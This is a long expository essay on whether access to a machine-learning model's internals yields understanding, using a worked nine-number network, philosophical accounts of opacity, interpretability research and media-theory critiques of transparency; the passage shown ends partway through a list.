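# Does seeing inside a system give knowledge of how it works? Transparency, mediation and machine-learning models

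## What can be seen in a machine-learning model, and what it would mean to understand it

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that an algorithm has set by working through examples, rather than on rules that a programmer has written. Most models now in wide use, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another. They translate, write software and recognise faces in photographs, but how they do these things is often unclear even to the people who built them.

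People call a machine-learning model a black box in two different situations. A company may keep the inside of its model secret, a problem that disclosure would solve. Or the inside may be open to anyone, but people who look may still not know how the model does what it does. In 1976 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote of machines and programs that "we can open them up and look inside". Sudmann quotes this remark at the head of an essay on deep learning in *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*. We can still look inside neural networks, but doing so does not guarantee that we will understand how they work.

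Calls for transparency in AI tend to assume that seeing inside a system is enough to know how it works. Critics answer that people always see a system through images, measures, tools and descriptions, each of which shapes what they see. How much this objection weakens the assumption depends on what there is to see in a model and on what kind of understanding someone wants.

The word "transparency" has more than one meaning. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish seeing *into* a device, which lets people inspect and question its workings, from seeing *through* it, as practised users do when they stop noticing a tool and attend only to the task. The black box problem is about seeing into a system, so transparency here means that the system's inner workings are open to inspection. Opacity means that someone lacks knowledge of the parts or steps that matter for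 explaining what the system does. A system can therefore be transparent and opaque at once.

### Weights, activations and training

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation for that input, which is passed on to other units. After training, the weights and constants (together, the model's parameters) stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are computed afresh each time. Anyone who looks inside a network therefore finds parameters, which they can read from a file without running the model, and activations, which exist only while the model is processing an input.

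A network's units are arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an image model whose first layers learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and whose deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations.

Training sets the parameters, typically starting from random values. The algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further examples, up to billions or trillions of them. Ordinarily, the procedure corrects only errors in the output. It does not reward intermediate numbers for matching anything a person could name, and nobody decides in advance what a given unit is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,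 2026) is a survey of mechanistic interpretability, which is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. The survey says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. It uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

Secrecy does not explain that gap. A language model is "an enormous collection of numbers", as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* puts it, and some companies let anyone download those numbers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI did so in July 2026 with its model Kimi K3. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download takes up 1.56 terabytes and holds 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, it was then the largest model available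 for download, and it uses about 50 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Reading one parameter a second without a break would take about 89,000 years. Scientific American also points out that a release of this kind can leave a model's training data and development history undisclosed.

### A network of nine numbers

We can test whether size is the only obstacle to understanding a model by looking at a network small enough to print in full. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its units use a function step(z), which is 1 if z is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

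- h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
- output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

The network contains nine numbers. Four weights of 1 connect the two inputs to h1 and h2, a weight of 1 connects h1 to the output unit, a weight of −1 connects h2 to the output unit, and each of these three units has a constant. Suppose both inputs are on. Then h1 receives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and h2 receives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so both switch on. The output unit receives 1 − 1 − 0.5, which is below zero, so it stays off. The other cases can be worked out the same way.

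| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training could have arrived at much the same thing. Say the constant in h2 stood at −2.5. Then h2 would never switch on, and the output would be 1 with both inputs on, where the examples call for 0. An algorithm would push the constant upwards until the error went away, which happens as soon as it has passed −2. Any value from there up to −1 does the job, so nothing hangs on its being exactly −1.5. (Real networks mostly use functions with a slope in place of step, because the algorithm has to work out which small change would help.)

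What does the network detect? "Exactly one input is on" fits all four rows. So does "some but not all of the inputs are on", and so does "an odd number of inputs are on". With two inputs these are one condition under three names. With three inputs they would be three conditions:

| Inputs on, out of three | Exactly one | Some but not all | An odd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
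| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network has only two inputs, so someone has to decide what would count as the same network with three. If x3 is connected to h1 and h2 with weights of 1 and the constants stay the same, the larger network detects whether exactly one input is on. But perhaps the 1.5 in h2 is there because it is 0.5 less than the number of inputs, so that h2 detects "all on". Keeping that relation changes the constant in h2 to −2.5, and the larger network then detects whether some but not all inputs are on. Detecting an odd number of active inputs instead requires an extra unit, h3 = step(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.5), which feeds the output with a weight of 1. This also continues a pattern in which each further threshold reverses the answer. Leaving the constants alone takes the least work, which may count in favour of "exactly one", but that is an argument from simplicity and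 can't be read off the network's nine numbers.

Neither more testing nor intervention can show whether h2 detects "at least two on" or "all on". The four rows already cover every possible case. Intervention means deliberately changing one part to see what follows. Holding h2 at 0 changes the output in the last row from 0 to 1, which shows that h2 turns the output off when both inputs are on, but this result fits both descriptions of h2.

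Facts from outside the network could settle which description is right. If an electrician built it to run a staircase light with a switch at each end, every flick of either switch should change the light, as should every flick of a third switch on the landing, so "an odd number" is the right description. If it raises an alarm when two sensors disagree, "some but not all" is better. For a trained network, the training examples might also settle it, provided they included cases with three inputs. Philosophers ask more generally what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists the candidates: a state's relation to the inputs, to the behaviour it leads to, to the training examples, to other internal states, or some mixture. On the four rows alone, the inputs and the behaviour leave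 the label for h2 undecided, but history or purpose might decide it, if those count towards what a state represents.

The three descriptions agree on every input the network can receive, and a person who has the four rows knows everything it will ever do. This is not true of a large model, which people use on inputs that nobody has tried. Two descriptions of a large model can fit every case tested so far and predict different outputs for the next. The parameters determine what the model will do, but a person who has only a description must run the model to find out whether the description is right.

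A network's behaviour also doesn't determine its mechanism. If we replace the two middle units with step(x1 − x2 − 0.5) and step(x2 − x1 − 0.5), and make the output step(h1 + h2 − 0.5), all four outputs stay the same, but no unit now responds to both inputs being on. Instead, one unit detects "x1 without x2" and the other detects "x2 without x1". This is a large part of the case for looking inside. Williams and colleagues write that a common motive for the field is that many algorithms can perform any given task, so success at the task does not reveal which one a model uses. Looking inside immediately distinguishes these two small networks. It is less certain to settle which mechanism a large trained network uses, because several accounts of its internal workings may pass the same tests.

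### Access, description, explanation and understanding

With the small network in hand it is easier to separate four things that arguments about black boxes often run together.

Access to the parts means being able to read or measure them, and perhaps alter them. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 and owns the hardware to run it has a great deal of access. A description is a true statement about the parts or the behaviour, such as "h2 is on only when both inputs are on". The four-row table is also a complete description of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour occurs.

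An explanation does give a reason, which here is that the output is off when both inputs are on *because* h2 cancels the contribution of h1. Philosophers of science call this kind of account mechanistic, meaning that it identifies parts, what they do, and how they are organised to produce the thing being explained. Williams and colleagues stress that such an account supports intervention, since whoever has it can tell what to change to get a different result. That also makes it testable in a way that the table is not. If the explanation is right, holding h2 at 0 should turn the output on when both inputs are on.

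Practice is looser than this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and that they have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks and done less to explain how and why they form. So "explaining the model" may mean explaining why it gave a particular output, or why training produced that mechanism and not the alternative with "x1 without x2" in it. An explanation of one may not explain the other.

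A person understands a system when they grasp how it works well enough to explain it, predict what it will do in new cases and say what would happen if it were changed. If the constant in the small network's output unit were +0.5 instead of −0.5, the output would be on in every case, because h2 is never on without h1, so the total can never fall below 0.5. Someone who understands the network can work this out, but someone who has only memorised the table, or learned the sentence about h2 and h1 by heart without following it, cannot.

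None of these guarantees the next. A person can have access to the K3 file and be able to describe almost nothing in it. A researcher may correctly report that a unit is active whenever a text mentions Paris without knowing whether the model uses that unit. An explanation can be correct but too long for anybody to hold in mind. Researchers also don't have to start with the first and work through the rest in order, because studying behaviour can help them find mechanisms. Williams and colleagues argue that systematically studying where a model fails can suggest which algorithm to look for, and for that reason they think the usual contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research is misleading.

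### Two accounts of opacity

Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition that most writers on opacity start from. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, which have too many steps, carried out too fast, for any person or group to check. He held that this was new, because before the 1940s nobody could automate the path from theory to application so that parts of it became wholly inaccessible to people. Opaque processes can still be used. According to the blog Crooked Timber, physicists went on relying on Monte Carlo simulations, which work by repeated random sampling, although some were inscrutable in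 practice.

Humphreys's definition makes opacity depend on the agent, and Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes two ways in which it does. First, people differ in what they know and what they want from a model, and so in which elements are relevant to them. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a proof that one mathematician needs and another finds too trivial to write down. Second, humans in general can take in only a limited amount of information, of limited complexity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the agent's limits. Claus Beisbart finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This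 is an advantage for neural networks, because if one missing element is enough for opacity, nearly everything is opaque, and progress in understanding the networks would not make them less opaque by that definition.

Whether a neural network is opaque depends on which of its elements count as "relevant". If they are its parameters and activations, the nine-number network is not opaque at all, and Kimi K3 is opaque because it has too many numbers, so it would be less opaque to a faster reader. But Humphreys also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a glass of water. A computer good enough to follow every molecule would leave its owner with "a mountain of computer tape" and no way to recognise the turbulence or the temperature in it. If the relevant elements are higher-level properties like these, reading faster would not help, because we lack the vocabulary to describe them.

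Greif gives a reason to expect this trouble in anything that runs on a computer. In an ordinary scientific model, people choose each part because it is meant to stand for something. A computer's elementary operations are simple and uniform, and work equally well for modelling the weather, a market or a sentence. So nobody can tell what a computation is about from its basic steps, however clearly they see them. In the small network, for example, adding and comparing with a threshold are the same operations whether the subject is staircase lights or faulty sensors. Greif allows an exception where the thing modelled is itself computational or shares key properties with a computation.

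The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity. In Greif's summary, a model has "h-opacity" (h for *how*) when an observer has no insight into how it operates, and "w-opacity" (w for *what*) when an observer has no insight into what it represents. Boge holds that w-opacity is peculiar to machine learning, because its models learn from data, picking up features that nobody specified beforehand. Either kind can occur without the other. The nine-number network has no h-opacity, but whether it detects "exactly one" or "an odd number" remains an open question. Conversely, engineers might establish by editing photographs that a model recognises wolves by the snow behind them, without knowing which of its units detect snow. Gim's *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* uses the distinction to criticise existing tools, arguing that many methods of explaining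 models mainly make the computation more visible and leave what the model has learned largely unresolved.

### Two claims about mediation

People understand even the nine numbers through decimal notation, a rule for step and a table whose columns somebody chose. With Kimi K3, there is far more in between. Software has to decode the file, and any statement about what a group of units does rests on a measurement, a diagram or a statistical tool. Mediation is the shaping of what people see by whatever stands between them and the object, and some critics of transparency argue that all access is mediated.

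The claim that mediated access is not real knowledge is different and much stronger. Access could be mediated in every case and still yield knowledge. Someone who has seen the small network only as a printed table still knows that its output is 0 when both inputs are on. The stronger claim follows from the weaker one only with a further premise, such as that the medium always alters what it carries and nobody can detect or correct the alteration. That premise needs its own argument, and it might hold for only some instruments.

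## The view that access to the inside gives knowledge

Defenders of inspection hold that looking inside a model can give knowledge that testing from outside cannot, as long as the model is simple enough to follow or researchers have a good enough method for studying it. Some of them therefore want simpler models, while others think the right method can succeed even on networks with billions of parameters. Ananny and Crawford object in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works, but defenders of inspection rarely go that far.

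### Models that a person can follow by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, identified three things people mean when they call a model transparent. Lipton uses the word to mean some understanding of how a model works, not just openness to inspection. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as when one question in a decision tree picks out all patients with blood pressure above some level. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that deep networks had no such guarantee.

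A model can have one of these properties without the others. The training of a linear model with ten thousand inputs may be predictable, but nobody can keep the trained model in mind. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can contain more than a million questions. Each prediction uses only 20 of them, so a person could trace any one prediction without grasping the whole tree. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are interpretable by nature, and thinks a compact neural network may be easier to grasp than a deep tree.

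People can see a model's weights and still misinterpret them. Lipton points out that in a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Frail people may be more likely both to get the vaccine and to catch flu, so without those inputs vaccination can act as a proxy for frailty. The weight is then positive, which makes it seem that vaccines cause flu.

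*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three senses of transparency, but describes algorithmic transparency as how open the mathematical process is from input to output. By that description, any network people can download is algorithmically transparent, although Lipton said that deep networks lack this property.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can understand for high-stakes decisions. The common alternative is to study a surrogate model, a simpler model built to imitate a complex one. Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the original it would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its users may not know which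 cases those are.

Even a surrogate that gives the right outputs may compute them differently from the original model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. ProPublica's model may therefore have lacked faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the original model computes.

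Against COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, Rudin sets a model that fits in four lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they are about as accurate as COMPAS. It searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin calls it a myth that such simple models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed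 by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Models that people could read helped them find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin makes this claim mainly for data in which each input is meaningful on its own, such as age or number of offences. For images, where a single pixel means little by itself, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Nobody has a short list of rules that can translate text or write software.

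The argument that every explanation of a black box must be wrong is also limited. It works against surrogates, which are meant to reproduce the original's outputs, but other explanations can leave things out without getting anything wrong. For example, "The output is off when both inputs are on because h2 cancels h1" is true of the nine-number network in the previous section, though it describes only part of that network. Rudin separately objects to explanations that omit too much. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, can look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". That is a reason to ask for more detail, but a partial explanation with enough detail might still succeed.

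### Following the steps without understanding them

Rudin's argument establishes that people who use a readable model as its own explanation cannot have a false account of its steps. But the argument also assumes that anyone who can follow the steps understands the model, which is not always true even in ordinary arithmetic. A clerk could be given the instruction "square a number n, then subtract (n − 1) × (n + 1)". For 7 the result is 49 − 48 = 1, and for 12 it is 144 − 143 = 1. The clerk could do this correctly for a hundred numbers and be as surprised by the last result as by the first. Someone who sees that (n − 1) × (n + 1) is always n² − 1 knows that the result will be 1 for every number, and that changing both 1s in the instruction to 2s will make it 4.

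In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that every network has a "straightforward explanation" of each output, which is a record of the whole computation from input to output. This record is a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it is usually too long and unstructured to be enlightening. On their account, someone understands a series of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict further ones. The description must also be compressed in a way that people can use, since zipping a file does not make its contents clearer.

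Following a list of four rules is nearly the same as understanding it. A person who keeps the CORELS list in mind can see that deleting the first rule would change the prediction only for men aged 18 to 20 with at most three prior offences. Lipton's strictest form of simulatability, in which a person contemplates the entire model at once, describes this understanding better than the ability to work through the calculations one by one. But a person can understand the rules in this way without knowing why they fit the data better than other rules, or whether they would hold in another county.

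### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) argues that there are three things to know about a computation, and calls knowledge of each a form of transparency. Here again, the word means more than openness to inspection. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

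Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. Someone may know that a program sorts names by swapping neighbours until none are out of order, without knowing how its code keeps track of the swaps. The reverse can happen with genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly recombines and mutates the most successful of many candidate programs. People have every line of the winning program, but it may be so long and odd that they cannot say what algorithm it follows. Large climate models written by people can become opaque in a similar way, because programmers add local fixes that make the whole model run but have no basis in climate theory.

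A judge could know the COMPAS scoring formula and software and still not know why a defendant received a particular score, because a clerk typed the wrong age. To explain the score, the judge would also need to know what data was entered in that particular run. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms and sometimes determine who gets bail. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

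People can have much of the knowledge that Creel distinguishes about a large neural network. They know the training algorithm, because somebody wrote it, and they can record a run in full, but they generally do not know the algorithm that the network has learned. Creel counts knowledge of either algorithm as functional transparency, so someone who knows only the training algorithm can easily overstate what they know.

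Humphreys once advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency where they could not get it and to improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks this advice is premature, because people can examine even a fast calculation after it has finished, and one kind of knowledge is worth having when the others are out of reach. Creel also notes that explanations in terms of mechanisms require access to the parts and the relations between them. This doesn't show that access is enough for such an explanation, so the case for inspecting large networks needs further argument.

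### Exact access to a large network

Anyone who holds a network's parameters can read every activation, copy the network, rerun it on the same input and change any number in it to see the effect. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain. (Rounding can make reruns of a network differ slightly on some hardware, but researchers can usually remove the difference.) Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researchers' position to that of a biologist who knew every reaction in every cell of a body, but they add that understanding "remains elusive". Researchers know what each unit does with its inputs but not which features the network relies on. Because features generally do not line up with single units or parameters, researchers have to propose them and test for them, much as physicists proposed particles they could not see.

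A language model can also answer questions, so perhaps it could report on its own workings. The privileged access hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues call it, holds that a language model, when asked in the right way, can draw on internal variables and intermediate computations that nobody can reliably recover from its behaviour alone, and that this makes it a better interpreter of itself than an outsider who sees only its behaviour. "Access" here means the model's own access, not researchers' access to its activations. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could report on its workings by design, because it worked by rules that people had written and could display the ones it had applied, but modern language models have no such list of rules to display.

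Barez and colleagues' most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments that alter a model's activations. Researchers find the typical difference between the activations for texts that involve a concept and for texts that do not, then add that difference to the model's activations as it runs. Models sometimes report the added concept although nobody trained them to. Indirect evidence comes from models trained to describe another model's activations in words, which usually do better if they start as copies of that model. But a copy might have this advantage simply because its own activations encode information in the same way, which would not show that the original can report on itself.

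Other results count against the hypothesis. In one experiment, models had to predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their outputs are. They did no better than when predicting the temperature of other models. Standard tests of whether a model can put activations into words can also be solved without access to the activations. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. For most purposes, therefore, researchers themselves have to interpret the models.

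### What philosophers ask of a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), describes how scientists look for one. They break the phenomenon into simpler functions (decomposition), then work out which parts perform those functions (localisation). They may then recompose the parts into a model to see how the whole works. In a network that recognises faces, for example, researchers might divide the task into detecting eyes, ears and noses, then look for the groups of units that detect each. The search stops at whatever parts the people concerned find unproblematic, so it need not continue down to the physics of the computer chip.

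Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They accept that existing tools answer particular questions well, such as which inputs mattered most to one decision. But these tools, even in combination, do not explain how the trained system works as a whole, and Kästner and Crook think people need such an explanation to anticipate how the system will behave in untested situations.

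Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the label would show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied CLIP's units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook write that this discovery made it easy to explain and predict what CLIP does with written labels.

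This is a good example of knowledge of a system's internals that applies beyond a single case, but it is still some way from an account of the whole system. Units that respond to both words and pictures explain how a label can make CLIP answer "phone" when the picture also shows an apple. To predict whether CLIP will answer "phone" or "apple", one would also need to know how strongly the label and the apple each affect the answer.

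On the philosophers' account, researchers with access to a system should propose functions, locate them and test the proposal by intervention. This assumes that there are functions to locate. Rabiza notes that functional decomposition takes a system's behaviour to result from sub-functions. This may be truer of some networks, or some parts of a network, than of others. Training favours whatever reduces the error, and could leave a network more like the climate models, with their accumulated fixes, than like a body with distinct organs. Many biological systems do have separable parts, which is encouraging but doesn't show that training produces them in networks.

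### Explanations that a network already contains

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. Their argument starts from the fact that networks do well on examples that were not in their training data. A person who has the equation for a pendulum and its starting position does not need a list of its later positions. Networks likewise handle new cases by picking up regularities in the data, so they must contain some structure more compact than a list of answers. That structure produces the network's answers, so an ideal description of it, which they call the "ur-explanation", would explain those answers. They allow that the ur-explanation may sometimes be dull, because a network can also memorise answers or rely on a collection of poor rules of thumb.

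From this they derive a definition of mechanistic interpretability, as the study of explanations of neural networks that meet four requirements.

| Requirement | The explanation must | It excludes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | concern the network itself | an account of a chatbot that appeals to its search tool |
| Ontic | refer to things that really exist | "the aether pushed the pen off the desk" |
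| Causal-mechanistic | trace causes step by step, without gaps | "ice cream sells well on days with shark attacks" |
| Falsifiable | be open to refutation by some possible result | an account that would fit any result |

The most contentious of these requirements is that the parts be real, since critics doubt whether the features that researchers report are in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher thinks some activations represent that a text mentions Paris. First, the activations must carry information about whether the text mentions Paris. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Third, it must be possible to mislead the model by copying in activations from a text that mentions Paris, making it more likely to treat another text as if it mentioned Paris.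 The last two tests require interventions, which exact access makes possible.

They then distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations there. Suppose someone explains the first of the two small networks in the previous section, whose middle units detect "at least one on" and "both on", as though it were the other, whose units detect "x1 without x2" and "x2 without x1". The explanation gives the right outputs but predicts the wrong values for the middle units for some inputs, so it is behaviourally faithful without being fully explanatorily faithful.

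| x1 | x2 | Actual h1 and h2 | h1 and h2 on the proposed explanation | Output on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The explanation gets every output right but gets the middle units right in only two of the four rows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that faithfulness is well defined because researchers can compare an explanation with the inside of the network as well as with its outputs.

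But a definition that compares numbers leaves out part of what people want from an explanation. An exact copy of the network's arithmetic matches perfectly, yet it is just the unenlightening record described earlier. A match also doesn't show what the numbers represent, since the rival descriptions of h2 in the previous section, "at least two on" and "all on", are both perfectly faithful by this definition.

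Researchers also can't look up the ur-explanation to check their own against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They apply it first to the network, which has probably captured some real structure in the data if it predicts new cases extremely well. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation, which is probably close to the ur-explanation if it successfully predicts the network's activations layer by layer and those activations pass Harding's tests.

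How likely an explanation is to be right, once it has passed a test, depends on how many wrong explanations would also have passed. If one candidate in a thousand is right, right ones always pass, and wrong ones pass 5% of the time, then about 50 wrong candidates pass for every right one, and an explanation that passes has only a 2% chance of being right. Philosophers call overlooking this the base rate fallacy, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a version of the argument that avoids it. If wrong explanations pass only once in 100,000 times, the chance rises to 99%. Exact access helps here because researchers can check an explanation at every layer and on as many inputs as they can run, which gives a wrong one many more chances to fail. Exact access does not help them choose between explanations that predict the same activations.

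Even a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can understand it. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which no person could understand, however they were translated. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true. They do not argue that either form is true, and they invite others to prove or refute the principle.

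They also accept much of what critics of transparency say about mediation. They agree that all access is mediated, that people cannot explain a network without bringing in theory of their own, and that the best explanation depends on what concepts its users already have and how precise they need it to be. But they hold that mediated access can still give knowledge, because an explanation can match or fail to match what the network computes.

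## The view that transparency is always mediated

Critics of transparency agree with Ayonrinde and Jaburi that all access to a system is mediated, but they draw a less hopeful conclusion. Most of them come from media theory, law and the social study of science, and many were writing about governments, companies and online platforms rather than neural networks. They object to the idea that people will see a system directly once they remove whatever blocks the view, as if through a clean window.

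### A medium that passes for no medium

The philosopher Emmanuel Alloa calls transparency "mediated immediacy", a phrase Koivisto (2021) takes up in *The Digital Rear Window*. A medium gives people the impression of direct contact, and the impression lasts only while they overlook the medium. In a presentation of Alloa's work, the Fondation Latsis (2023) describes the runner from Marathon as the perfect medium, because he delivered the news of the Athenian victory and fell down dead, leaving only the message. People expect much the same of newspapers, screens and reports, which are supposed to carry an already complete message and add nothing to it.

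Alloa's essay *Transparency: A magic concept of modernity* (2018) traces how an optical phenomenon came, from the eighteenth century onwards, to stand for ideals of self-knowledge, morality and politics. Aristotle called media such as air and water *diaphanes*. Drawing on Alloa, Prokopijević's *The ambivalence of transparency* (2026) explains that, for Aristotle, such a medium both let vision through and caused things to appear. The second role complicates the case against transparency, because if nothing appears without a medium, the medium is necessary for seeing as well as a possible source of error.

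Koivisto, who teaches public law, applies the idea to government. Nobody can see a government or its power directly. Citizens see statistics, minutes, reports and performances, all of which somebody made and could have made differently. People who demand transparency want to remove whatever officials have staged for them, so they distrust made images, but they also cannot do without them. Koivisto therefore calls the ideal of transparency "icono-ambivalent".

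Koivisto also distinguishes imitation that copies an appearance, as a portrait photograph does, from imitation that can only convey an idea, as in a chart of how a bill becomes law, a process with no appearance to copy. The same distinction applies inside a neural network. Anyone can copy the parameters exactly, but what the network has learned has no appearance, so researchers who report a feature have to construct a representation of it themselves.

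Koivisto argues that people in the digital world see things through two layers. One is the disclosure, such as a health ministry's table of infections. The other is the algorithm that determines which tables, headlines and posts reach a given person's screen. Two neighbours may receive different selections without knowing that anything was selected. Koivisto concludes that seeing with one's own eyes no longer guarantees privileged access to reality. But Koivisto, who began the essay during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, also writes that the virus is real however good or bad the reports about it are, and that people need objective knowledge of the world. The virus is not an abstraction, as power and government are. A network's parameters are more like the virus, since the file holds the same numbers whoever reads it. It is harder to say whether features are like the virus or like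 power, and much of the dispute about interpretability depends on the answer.

### Mistaking the panel for the plant

In *Transparency*, Flyverbom (2016) calls the technologies that people use to make organisations visible "disclosure devices". Flyverbom argues that with any such device, somebody has selected what to show, the view runs in a particular direction, and the people who look still have to interpret what they see.

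A police officer's body camera misses what happened before it started recording, and the events of the previous 30 seconds may decide who was to blame. An officer and a civil rights lawyer can watch the same recording and disagree about what it shows. When one party can see more than the other, it also matters who can see whom. Facebook's privacy settings, for example, let users choose which other users see their posts, but the company still collects and uses the data.

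People can fail to notice that information has been selected because all of it is true. Google's Transparency Reports record demands that governments make of the company. According to Flyverbom, Google began to discuss the limits of these reports only after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. One limit was that the US government did not allow it to share information about some national security requests. A reader could have checked every figure in the earlier reports and still have been wrong about the total number of demands. The quantity of material can also force a selection. When Mark Zuckerberg spent an hour answering questions on Facebook, he had close to 70,000 questions and comments to choose from.

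Flyverbom's most useful example for machine learning is the operator of a nuclear plant or aeroplane who cannot tell the signals on the control panel from the state of the system. Suppose a lamp goes out when the panel has sent a valve the signal to close, and the operator takes this to mean that the valve is closed. If the valve has jammed open, the operator is wrong even though the lamp is working correctly. Someone who studies a diagram of a network can likewise mistake a box in the diagram for a part of the network.

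The example works only because the plant's state does not depend on what its instruments show. The operator is mistaken because the valve is open, and a colleague could find that out from a pressure gauge. The colleague's view of the valve is also mediated, since the gauge is another instrument, but the gauge does not depend on the lamp. Flyverbom's warning against confusing an instrument with its object therefore assumes that people can sometimes know enough about the object to notice the confusion.

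### From observation to control

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford describe the ideal of transparency as the belief that observation produces insight, which produces the knowledge people need to govern a system and hold it to account. They say this ideal assumes that truth is correspondence with facts, and therefore that people who uncover more facts have more of the truth. They then list ten ways the ideal falls short.

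Seven of these mainly concern power, trust and conduct:

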